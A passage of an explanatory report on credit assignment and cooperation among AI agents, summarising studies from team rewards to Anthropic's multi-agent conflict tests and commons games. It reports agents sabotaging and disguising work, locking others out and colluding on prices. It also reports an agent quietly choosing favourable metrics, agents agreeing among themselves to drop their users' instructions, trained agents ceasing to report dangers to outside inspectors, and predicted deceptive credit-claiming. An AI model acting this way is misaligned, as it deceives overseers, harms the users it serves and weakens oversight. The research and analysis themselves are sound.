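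A one-sided transfer can even benefit the agent that gives up reward. If only agent 1 promises 30% of its reward to the other, it will still defect, because defection earns it more. Agent 2 then gets 1.5 points by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates, and agent 1 keeps 3.5. Both do better than the 1 point each they would get from mutual defection without a transfer, but the split is about as unequal as in extortion.

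### One reward for the whole team

The most direct solution is a *team reward*, in which every agent receives the group's total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would get 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating raises an agent's reward whatever its partner does, so the dilemma disappears. The remaining problem is *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent's actions changed the result.

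Suppose 100 agents each add an amount to the total that varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. If one agent finds an action that adds 1 to the total, it has to detect this improvement amid variation ten times as large. The agent would need to try the old and new actions about 800 times each to make the improvement twice its standard error. If its reward reflected only its own contribution, it would need to try each about 8 times. Rewarding agents with the average instead of the sum does not help, because it shrinks the improvement and the variation by the same factor.

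Sharing rewards can also make learning easier. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simple environment. Visiting one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another, where any agent can collect it. An agent that works only for itself gets no reward when it visits the first place. A team member gets a share if a teammate is collecting at that moment, so it learns that the visit is worthwhile. But if sharing makes every action yield the same reward, agents can't learn which actions are better. Larger teams increase both the benefit and this risk.

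A team reward can also produce *lazy agents*. Suppose one agent has learned to do most of a task while its teammate is still trying actions at random. The teammate mostly gets in the way, which lowers the team's reward, so it learns to do nothing. Staying out of the way is the most useful thing it can do at its current level of skill, so it is not being selfish. But it never gets the practice it would need to become useful.

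*Free-riding* is different because the agent could help but gains by not doing so. This is Holmström's moral hazard, in which an agent bears the full burden of its effort but receives only a share of the benefit. If an effort lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and adds 5 to the group's result, an equal share of the 5 outweighs the loss in a team of four but not in a team of six. A company has to divide its revenue among its staff, but a developer can credit every agent with the full 5, because training rewards are only numbers. The designer can therefore avoid this kind of free-riding in training by crediting each agent with the full benefit or by dividing the loss as well.

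Agents can miss the best joint action even when they have no conflict of interest and there is no noise. Claus and Boutilier analysed this problem in 1998. Suppose two agents share responsibility for a faulty program. Each can rewrite it, patch it or leave it alone, and both receive the reward shown.

| | Agent 2 rewrites | Agent 2 patches | Agent 2 leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rewrites** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
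| **Agent 1 patches** | −20 | 6 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 leaves it** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Rewriting together is best, but the program breaks if one agent rewrites it while the other patches it. Learning can go wrong as follows:

1. At first, both agents choose at random. Rewriting and patching each average −3.3, while leaving the program alone averages 1.3, so both learn to leave it.
2. Once the partner usually leaves it, patching yields 4 and rewriting 0, so the agents learn to patch.
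3. Once both patch, they receive 6 each. An agent that tries rewriting alone gets −20, so neither changes.

### Why some selfishness can help

A team reward can also lead agents to divide their work badly. In an earlier study, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Cleanup, the full version of the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Each agent's reward combined its own apples, the average for its team of two and the average for all six, with weights that the researchers varied.

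| Weight on own reward | Weight on team of two | Weight on all six | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that put 20% of the weight on their own reward earned 33% more than agents that shared everything, while completely selfish agents did worst. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received the same reward as the pickers, so they had little reason to learn to pick. With a small reward for their own apples, two of the cleaners switched to picking, and the remaining two could keep the river clean enough for four pickers.

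An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the average reward of all six agents values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's. This corresponds to k = 1.5 in the software example, where any weight above 2/3 on an agent's own contribution stopped it from helping. Whether a given degree of selfishness does harm therefore depends on the task.

Radke, Larson and Brecht also tested 25 agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents cooperated most when they shared rewards fully, and selfishness reduced cooperation. Cooperating in that game is a single move, so the agents had no roles to divide. In Cleanup they had to learn who should do what, and a small personal reward made the effects of each agent's actions easier to detect.

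### Crediting each agent with the difference it made

A better measure of each agent's contribution could give it a clear signal without making it selfish. Wolpert and Tumer proposed one in 2001, the *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

The table shows how much each choice adds to an agent's reward under three ways of assigning credit. It uses the software example, in which working alone adds 3 to the agent's own output and helping adds 5 to its partner's. G is the group's result, and G₋ᵢ is what that result would have been if agent i had done nothing.

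| Reward based on | Working alone | Helping | Advantage of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completes | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Equal share, 2 agents | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Equal share, 100 agents | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Difference reward | 3 | 5 | +2 |

Rewarding agents for the tasks they complete themselves encourages them to work alone, although helping is better for the group. Giving each agent an equal share of the group's reward favours helping, but in a large team the advantage is tiny compared with the variation in reward caused by the other agents. The difference reward keeps the full advantage of 2 at any team size.

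It works because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what agent i does. Any action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by the same amount, so the agent's interest still matches the group's. When contributions add up, subtracting G₋ᵢ also removes the other agents' contributions and the noise they bring. In the team of 100, each agent's reward would vary by about 1 instead of 10.

It is hard to find out what would have happened without the agent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) used a variant that compares the result with the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. If helping adds 5 and working alone adds 3, an agent that does each half the time adds 4 on average, so it gets +1 for helping and −1 for working alone.

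They tested this in two simulations, one where agents spread out over landmarks and one where they chased prey. When the agents could calculate rewards exactly, the method did better than all its rivals and still worked well when the number of agents rose from three to eight. When they had to estimate the reward function from experience, it still did well at chasing prey but struggled with eight agents at the landmarks. Small errors matter because the method subtracts one large number from another to find a small difference.

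The difference reward would have other weaknesses even with perfect estimates. It does not help the two agents stuck patching their program, because switching to a rewrite still lowers both G and Dᵢ by 26. When two agents do the same job, it also gives neither any credit if one would have been enough, and gives each full credit if the job needed both.

An agent's measured contribution also depends on when the evaluator removes it for the comparison. Suppose a team would produce 10 with an agent and 5 without it. The agent then hides its notes, which lowers the team's output to 9 but means the others could produce only 2 if it stopped working. If the evaluator removes the agent only after it has hidden the notes, its measured contribution rises from 5 to 7. If the evaluator instead reruns the whole project without the agent, the team still produces 5, so the agent's credit falls to 4.

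### Help that nobody sees

Credit assignment is especially hard when an agent benefits from something it never observed. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards designed a small game in which two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn 1 more if they open both doors within 150 steps. After using the key, the first agent must drop it where the other can find it. The second agent sees only the nine squares around it, so when it finds the key, it cannot tell whether the first agent left it there.

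An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so the agents have no conflict of interest. Yet agents trained with each of the nine learning methods that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Several of these methods were designed for credit assignment in teams, including COMA, which estimates how much one agent's action improved the group's result. Some agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key.

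Dropping the key has no value until the partner has learned to pick it up and use it. Early in training the partner usually has not learned this, so even a perfect difference reward for dropping the key would be zero. By the time the partner could use the key, the agents have already learned to keep it.

Telling agents what action they had just taken helped, but only with the simplest method, a policy-gradient learner without a shared critic or other components designed for teams. Telling them whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Because the agents had memory, knowing their last action let them connect the reward with having dropped the key many steps earlier. Their success still varied a lot between runs, and Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction, inspired by LOLA, for the way the group's reward depends on the other agent's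 changing policy.

### Credit in teams of language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a difference reward to pairs of language models solving mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning. The other, the Solver, reads that reasoning, which it may use, ignore or misunderstand, and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. The Thinker therefore gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway, and loses reward if its reasoning misled the Solver.

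Some Solvers did better alone than with a Thinker, but a shared reward would have credited both models for every correct answer. The method cannot compare results with and without the Solver, because the pair gives no answer without it. The Solver's reward instead combines its scores with and without the Thinker.

The gains were small. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models trained with GRPO, or 5 to 11 more correct answers. Its results on other problem sets were better in some cases and worse in others. With GSPO, another training algorithm, one model gained 1.4 points on MATH500 and another lost 2.6. CCPO also used more computation, because it had to generate and check the extra answers.

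Li and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation, in which the models rate their own and each other's contributions. A separate check of the final answer gives both models a reward of +1 or −1, and the ratings shift this reward by at most a small amount. A model with a high rating gets a slightly larger reward when the answer is right and a slightly larger penalty when it is wrong. It therefore gains by claiming credit for answers it expects to be right and playing down its part in the rest. The results were again mixed.

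Anderson warns about training of this general kind, in which agents earn more reward when an evaluator thinks they contributed more. He expects it to encourage them to free-ride, claim credit deceptively and hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. For example, research agents that can read each other's code might learn to make their own changes hard to follow. Adding another model to watch for this might only teach them to do it more subtly, because the behaviour would still earn more reward. This is a prediction, not an observed result, and it applies most directly to rewards based on impressions of who contributed. An agent can't raise its score by persuading the evaluator if the evaluator measures its contribution by rerunning the task without it, but rerunning long projects for every agent would take a lot of compute.

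### What a model learns from collective rewards

Another option is to accept the noise and give every agent the same reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* with a 120-billion-parameter language model that plays every role in a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies communicate through a message board, and training reinforces or discourages everything they wrote according to the organisation's total reward, without estimating what each copy contributed.

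Over 200 training steps, the approach raised the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team projects in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training agents on a team reward alone matched methods designed for credit assignment in the video game StarCraft. However, they needed large batches of training data to overcome the noise, and they are unsure whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

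The model was also tested at different stages of training on social dilemmas it had not trained on. In one of these, a public goods game, the agents' contributions rose and then collapsed.

| Training step | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| 50 | About half |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

Agents at every stage of training contributed generously in the first round. But from step 150 on, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games, up from 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

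In a stag hunt with eight agents, at least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents wrote more often about the safe, guaranteed reward for hunting hare and the risk that others would not join in, but not about self-interest. By contrast, agents divided into two groups became much less likely to spend resources on harming the other group.

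Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional, so it held up where agents could enforce it and declined where it depended on trust. A likely reason is that a collective reward does not distinguish an agent that wants a high reward for itself from one that wants the group to do well. Both behave identically when all agents receive the same reward, so training favours neither aim. Only a game with separate rewards shows which aim the model has acquired. This explanation is untested. The researchers did not train a comparable model on individual tasks alone, so the decline may come from reinforcement learning in general.

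Loyalty to the group can also harm people outside it. In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee. None did so at any stage, but they mostly stopped reporting the danger. At step 50, at least one agent contacted an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 on, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In a second scenario, reports of a planned cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training did not reward agents for reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this.

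### Giving until nothing is left

An agent can also give up too much for the group. In another of the Avalon-M1 tests, a crew of eight is running out of air, and two must leave and die so that the other six survive. At step 50, too many agents left, causing an average of 0.73 needless deaths per run. By step 200 the average had fallen to 0.20, but in 2 of the 30 runs too few agents left and the air ran out for everyone still aboard. In some sense all the agents shared the goal of keeping the crew alive, but that goal did not determine which of them should leave.

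In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) observed models giving up more to help others. Five small language models spend energy on every word they generate and earn it by answering questions correctly. Larger models use more energy per word. A model that runs out of energy shuts down until another donates some. Hansen and colleagues told the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each.

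Models told to maximise their own energy never donated. The three smallest earned more than they spent and stayed active throughout, while the two largest always ran out of energy. When told to maximise the group's total instead, one of the small models, Gemma4-E4B, used 29% of its turns to donate and shut down in two of the five runs. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models.

These donations probably worked against the goal the models had been given. The two largest models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy for each unit they spent. At that rate, a donation of 100 units to the less efficient one would bring back about 36. A model that had calculated the effect on the total would have left both of them switched off, yet the donors kept reviving them. In a version where larger models spent no more energy per word than smaller ones, no model ran out of energy and none donated.

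The agents in this study got their goals from instructions, so the study does not show what training on a collective reward would produce. But it shows that an agent willing to sacrifice its own interest can still fail its group by misjudging the group's interest. A reward based on the group's actual total would discourage donations that lead to later losses for the group, provided the donor could trace those losses back to its gift.

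## What do today's AI agents do when their instructions conflict, and which rules help?

A developer can reward every agent for the group's result only if it controls all the agents. Agents that work for different users have separate instructions, and sometimes no outcome can satisfy all the instructions.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of agents with conflicting instructions. The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. They told one copy to translate a Python program on a fourth machine into Rust, another to translate the same program into Go, and the third to translate it into TypeScript. No copy knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 per model.

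The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could fully carry out its instructions. Their goals still overlapped, because none of the three users would get a working program if the agents never stopped fighting over the language.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own changes, sabotaged the others' work and sometimes disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage became more aggressive as it went on. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

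- *Force*: one agent locked the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one agent gave up.
- *Truce*: all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way.
- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

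The 98% figure is based only on how episodes ended, and in some of them one Mythos 5 agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, because they can also take forceful action sooner. It says the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. The agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

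### A contest that two users lost

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament. They built the program in each language, compared how well the versions performed and agreed to keep the winner. In one case the Rust agent proposed the tournament because it expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

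*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement that only the agents had made. A user might still prefer a tournament to a fight. If a finished program in the user's chosen language is worth 1 to that user and any other outcome is worth 0, a fair three-way contest is worth 1/3 to each user in advance, while an endless fight is worth 0. But this contest was not fair, and the users may not have cared about performance. One might have wanted Go because the staff already knew it, for example. Asking a human leaves that choice with the users.

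The commentary argues that an orchestrator, a program with the authority to choose one language before work began, would have prevented the conflict. Giving one agent a title is not enough. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a prompt named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the result.

### When copies make the same mistake

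Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Similarity could have helped these agents cooperate, as it did for the Q-learners that shared one table of estimates. But an agent benefits from similarity only if it considers that similarity when choosing, and these agents evidently did not.

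Similar choices are especially harmful when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs had needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, but language models have already learned what a price war is and can propose avoiding one. Several Claude models also colluded on prices in Vending-Bench Arena.

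After the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition. The evidence for collusion therefore depends on how far the price was above cost.

### Working together, or just keeping apart

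Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, which took effect only when someone merged them. The researchers measured what fraction of proposals the agents merged and how much code they shared. An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the fraction that others wrote. Its overall score is the average across files, weighted by the fraction of each file it wrote itself, so small edits to other agents' files count for little. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while one that wrote half of each scores 0.5.

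| Models | Proposals merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, as agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by not doing joint work. Every model's games were bad, so better coordination did not lead to a good product.

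Agents lose little by working separately when the task divides easily. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared their findings on a forum and reviewed each other's work. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently, but generated about four times as much text. Roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, both groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods complemented each other.

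Agents that share a goal must also judge what to believe. In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

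In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more suspicious in general would help against the lying scout but make a group even less likely to believe the one member who holds the decisive fact.

All these experiments used prompted Claude models with no training for the games, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning would produce in the games or which part of the models' earlier training caused their behaviour. The agents also mostly met copies of themselves, which makes identical mistakes more likely than among agents from different companies. The researchers say that behaviour in real use inspired the conflict over the program, but they created it deliberately, so the 98% figure does not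 measure how often such conflicts arise in practice.

### Four kinds of rule

Anthropic's agents had to improvise a way out of their conflict. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave language models established rules for cooperating and compared the results. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them.

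Without any added rule, the five newer models almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games. Earlier studies found that reasoning models cooperated less than conventional ones, but that difference disappeared here because the newer conventional models defected too.

The rules work as follows, with examples that use the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

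Under *repetition*, the same players meet again, so they can reciprocate. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. With the payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation when that chance is at least 50%.

With *reputation*, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A player who defects can then lose future cooperation, even if it never meets the same partner again. In a fuller version, players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps them tell whether a defection was punishment or selfishness.

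*Mediation* lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

| | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

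Delegating to the mediator is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the partner delegates too. The players have to trust the mediator but not each other.

*Contracts* let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that player 2.5 points. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Once both players have signed, each does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

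Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of rule can support full cooperation between rational players, if the games with repetition or reputation are likely enough to continue. For reputation, the strictest version of the proof uses the fuller records. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium under every rule. If both players refuse to delegate or sign, neither gains by being the only one to accept.

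### Which rules worked

The researchers paired every model with every other and rescaled the payoffs so that everyone scores 0 when all defect and 1 when all cooperate. The table shows the average for all six models, the average after simulated selection, and the scores of four of the models before selection.

| Rule | All six models | After selection | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
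|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not tested | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

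Contracts and mediation worked best, even though the models had to design them as well as follow them. Each player proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to everyone who accepted it. A group often needed only one well-designed proposal. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small open model, often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

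A score above 1, like Gemini's with contracts, means the model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with contracts than with mediation because it was sometimes too generous to players that defected, though its results varied widely.

Reputation worked worst, and models did better when they were shown less of the record. They often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record, and they defected in 80% to 100% of cases against partners that had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A good record therefore did not benefit an agent, so agents had no reason to build one. Models facing a changing set of partners often mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions in their written reasoning, but they did not mention reciprocity.

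For the column "After selection", Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. They began with equal numbers of each model and let the better earners spread over 1,000 steps. Without a rule, the more cooperative models were driven out. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead drove out models that defected or failed to use the rule, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner but ended as the second-worst because it had fewer partners left to profit from.

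Pressure to maximise individual reward can therefore increase cooperation once a rule makes cooperation profitable, though a rule that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. This selection only changed how common each of six already trained models was. Reinforcement learning could produce new behaviour, including ways to exploit a badly written contract, but Tewolde and colleagues leave training agents on these games to future work. Their contracts and mediators also always worked as specified, whereas a real contract needs someone to enforce it.

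### Paying a fair share without weighing the risk

Agents that cooperate by habit may not respond when the reasons for cooperating change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game designed to represent efforts to prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it does not, there is a probability p that they all lose everything.

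An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If every player contributes that share, each keeps 20 units. If no one contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal when the risk p is 1/2, so the group as a whole should contribute nothing when the risk is lower and meet the target exactly when it is higher.

When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where contributing only lost them units. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk.

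The prompt had not given the models a goal. The table shows the results after Huynh and colleagues made the wording more neutral and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. Neutral wording alone had changed little.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
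| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When told the goal, most models stopped contributing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the full share at high risk. At a 10% risk, contributing nothing is worth 36 on average, while contributing the equal share is worth at most 20. A very cautious player might still choose the certain 20, so contributions at zero risk are clearer evidence of habit. When asked separately, three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly identified which choice paid more at each risk, but this hardly affected how they played.

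### Free-riders and last-round defectors

Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, and most of the other models took advantage of this. When playing with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each contributed less than 20. Haiku and Gemini stopped when the pool reached the target, but Luna contributed less from the start. All players in a game face the same risk, so those who contribute less have a higher expected payoff unless disaster is certain. All the other models therefore earned more than Grok when they played with it.

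This free-riding did the group little harm. Five Grok agents contributing 4 units each per round would reach 120 in six rounds on their own, so further contributions would have been wasted. Their partners gained because the Grok agents contributed more than the group needed.

A player that stops contributing at the end can do much more damage. When the pool was one round of equal shares short of the target, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in the last round in 92% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If the target requires an exact share from every member, any one of them can make the group fail. Groups that had contributed a little extra in earlier rounds, such as those of Claude Haiku 4.5, could make up for the missing contribution.

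Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy whoever earns more, and found that whether competition removed the models that let their groups down depended on the size of the population. In a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which earned more than its partners because it contributed less, even when this caused the group to fail. At a 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because the Qwen agents now also did badly when grouped with each other. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, extortion also did well only in very small populations.

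The five models were mostly small or fast versions suited to running many agents, and each condition had only ten games. The results reveal little about the strongest models of late 2026, but they show why a model's high success rate with copies of itself is weak evidence that it will cooperate sensibly with other models.

### A lake that agents must share

The harm from overuse in these games ends with the game, but in a shared fishery, overuse also reduces what is left for later. Piatti and colleagues simulated this in GovSim in 2024. In its standard fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so every agent can catch 120 tons in 12 months. If each catches 20, the lake is empty after one month.

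*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study kept the fishery going, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catch. Later work has found ways for agents to do better without enforcement. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has language models first work out how their roles and resources overlap. In one example, each of five agents using this method independently chose the sustainable catch of 10 tons.

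*Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning rule by which agents in identical positions look for the action that would be best if all of them took it. The rule relies on the agents being similar, which Anthropic's agents had also been in the prisoner's dilemma but had failed to use. In groups of 5 and of 200, the learners kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 120 tons each. But during training, they all had to try the same new action at the same time. When they explored independently, they made little progress towards the right values. Agents from different companies would have no obvious way to coordinate their exploration, and a partner that learned by a different rule might catch more than the others.

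### Laws that agents write for themselves

Agents that cannot rely on similarity could write their own rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents govern the fishery by passing laws. After each round of fishing, they discussed the situation and proposed laws written as short computer programs. The software tested each law and showed its effects before the agents voted. Any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member.

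Every agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out if it could not cover that from its catch or savings. The group as a whole needed 35. Rehm tested eight models under three conditions, with 40 runs of each. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it had expelled members.

| Condition | Sustainable catch per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
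|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking lake | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, raising the number of successes from 21 to 30. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws did not noticeably help when fish were scarce.

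In the harshest condition, the final catch of 28 could feed exactly four agents, so the group needed either earlier savings or fewer members. The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. In the test results across the three conditions, 16.9% of proposals named an agent to expel, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches. Many of the proposed expulsion laws were also poorly designed, since most of those in the harshest condition tried to remove at least two agents at once.

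Rehm then changed the conditions of government in the harshest version:

- *A shared treasury of 100 units* raised success to 27.5%. Once the lake had shrunk, the group was short by 7 units per round, so the treasury could cover over 14 such rounds. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived.
- *Extended reasoning* also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group had reduced its membership.
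- *A dictator* who could pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, which was not a significant improvement.

More reasoning made agents better at saving the group here, although it had reduced contributions in earlier public goods experiments. With the treasury, the group succeeded just as often and didn't have to choose who should go.

Whether a law passed also depended on how the ballot presented it. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked agents to vote on versions that differed mainly in when an agent would be expelled. When the expulsion was immediate and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when it would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters had noticed the expulsion, since two thirds mentioned it in their explanations, and even more did so when they saw the full program. Agents opposed their own expulsion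 more than another agent's only when the ballot said whom the law would remove.

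## Is it enough to align each system with its own user?

Much AI safety research aims to make each AI system do what its own user or developer wants. Even complete success would not resolve conflicts between users, because a system that faithfully serves one person also takes that person's side. If two people send agents to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent serves its user best by defecting, so both users get a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both agents cooperated.

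### Control and cooperation

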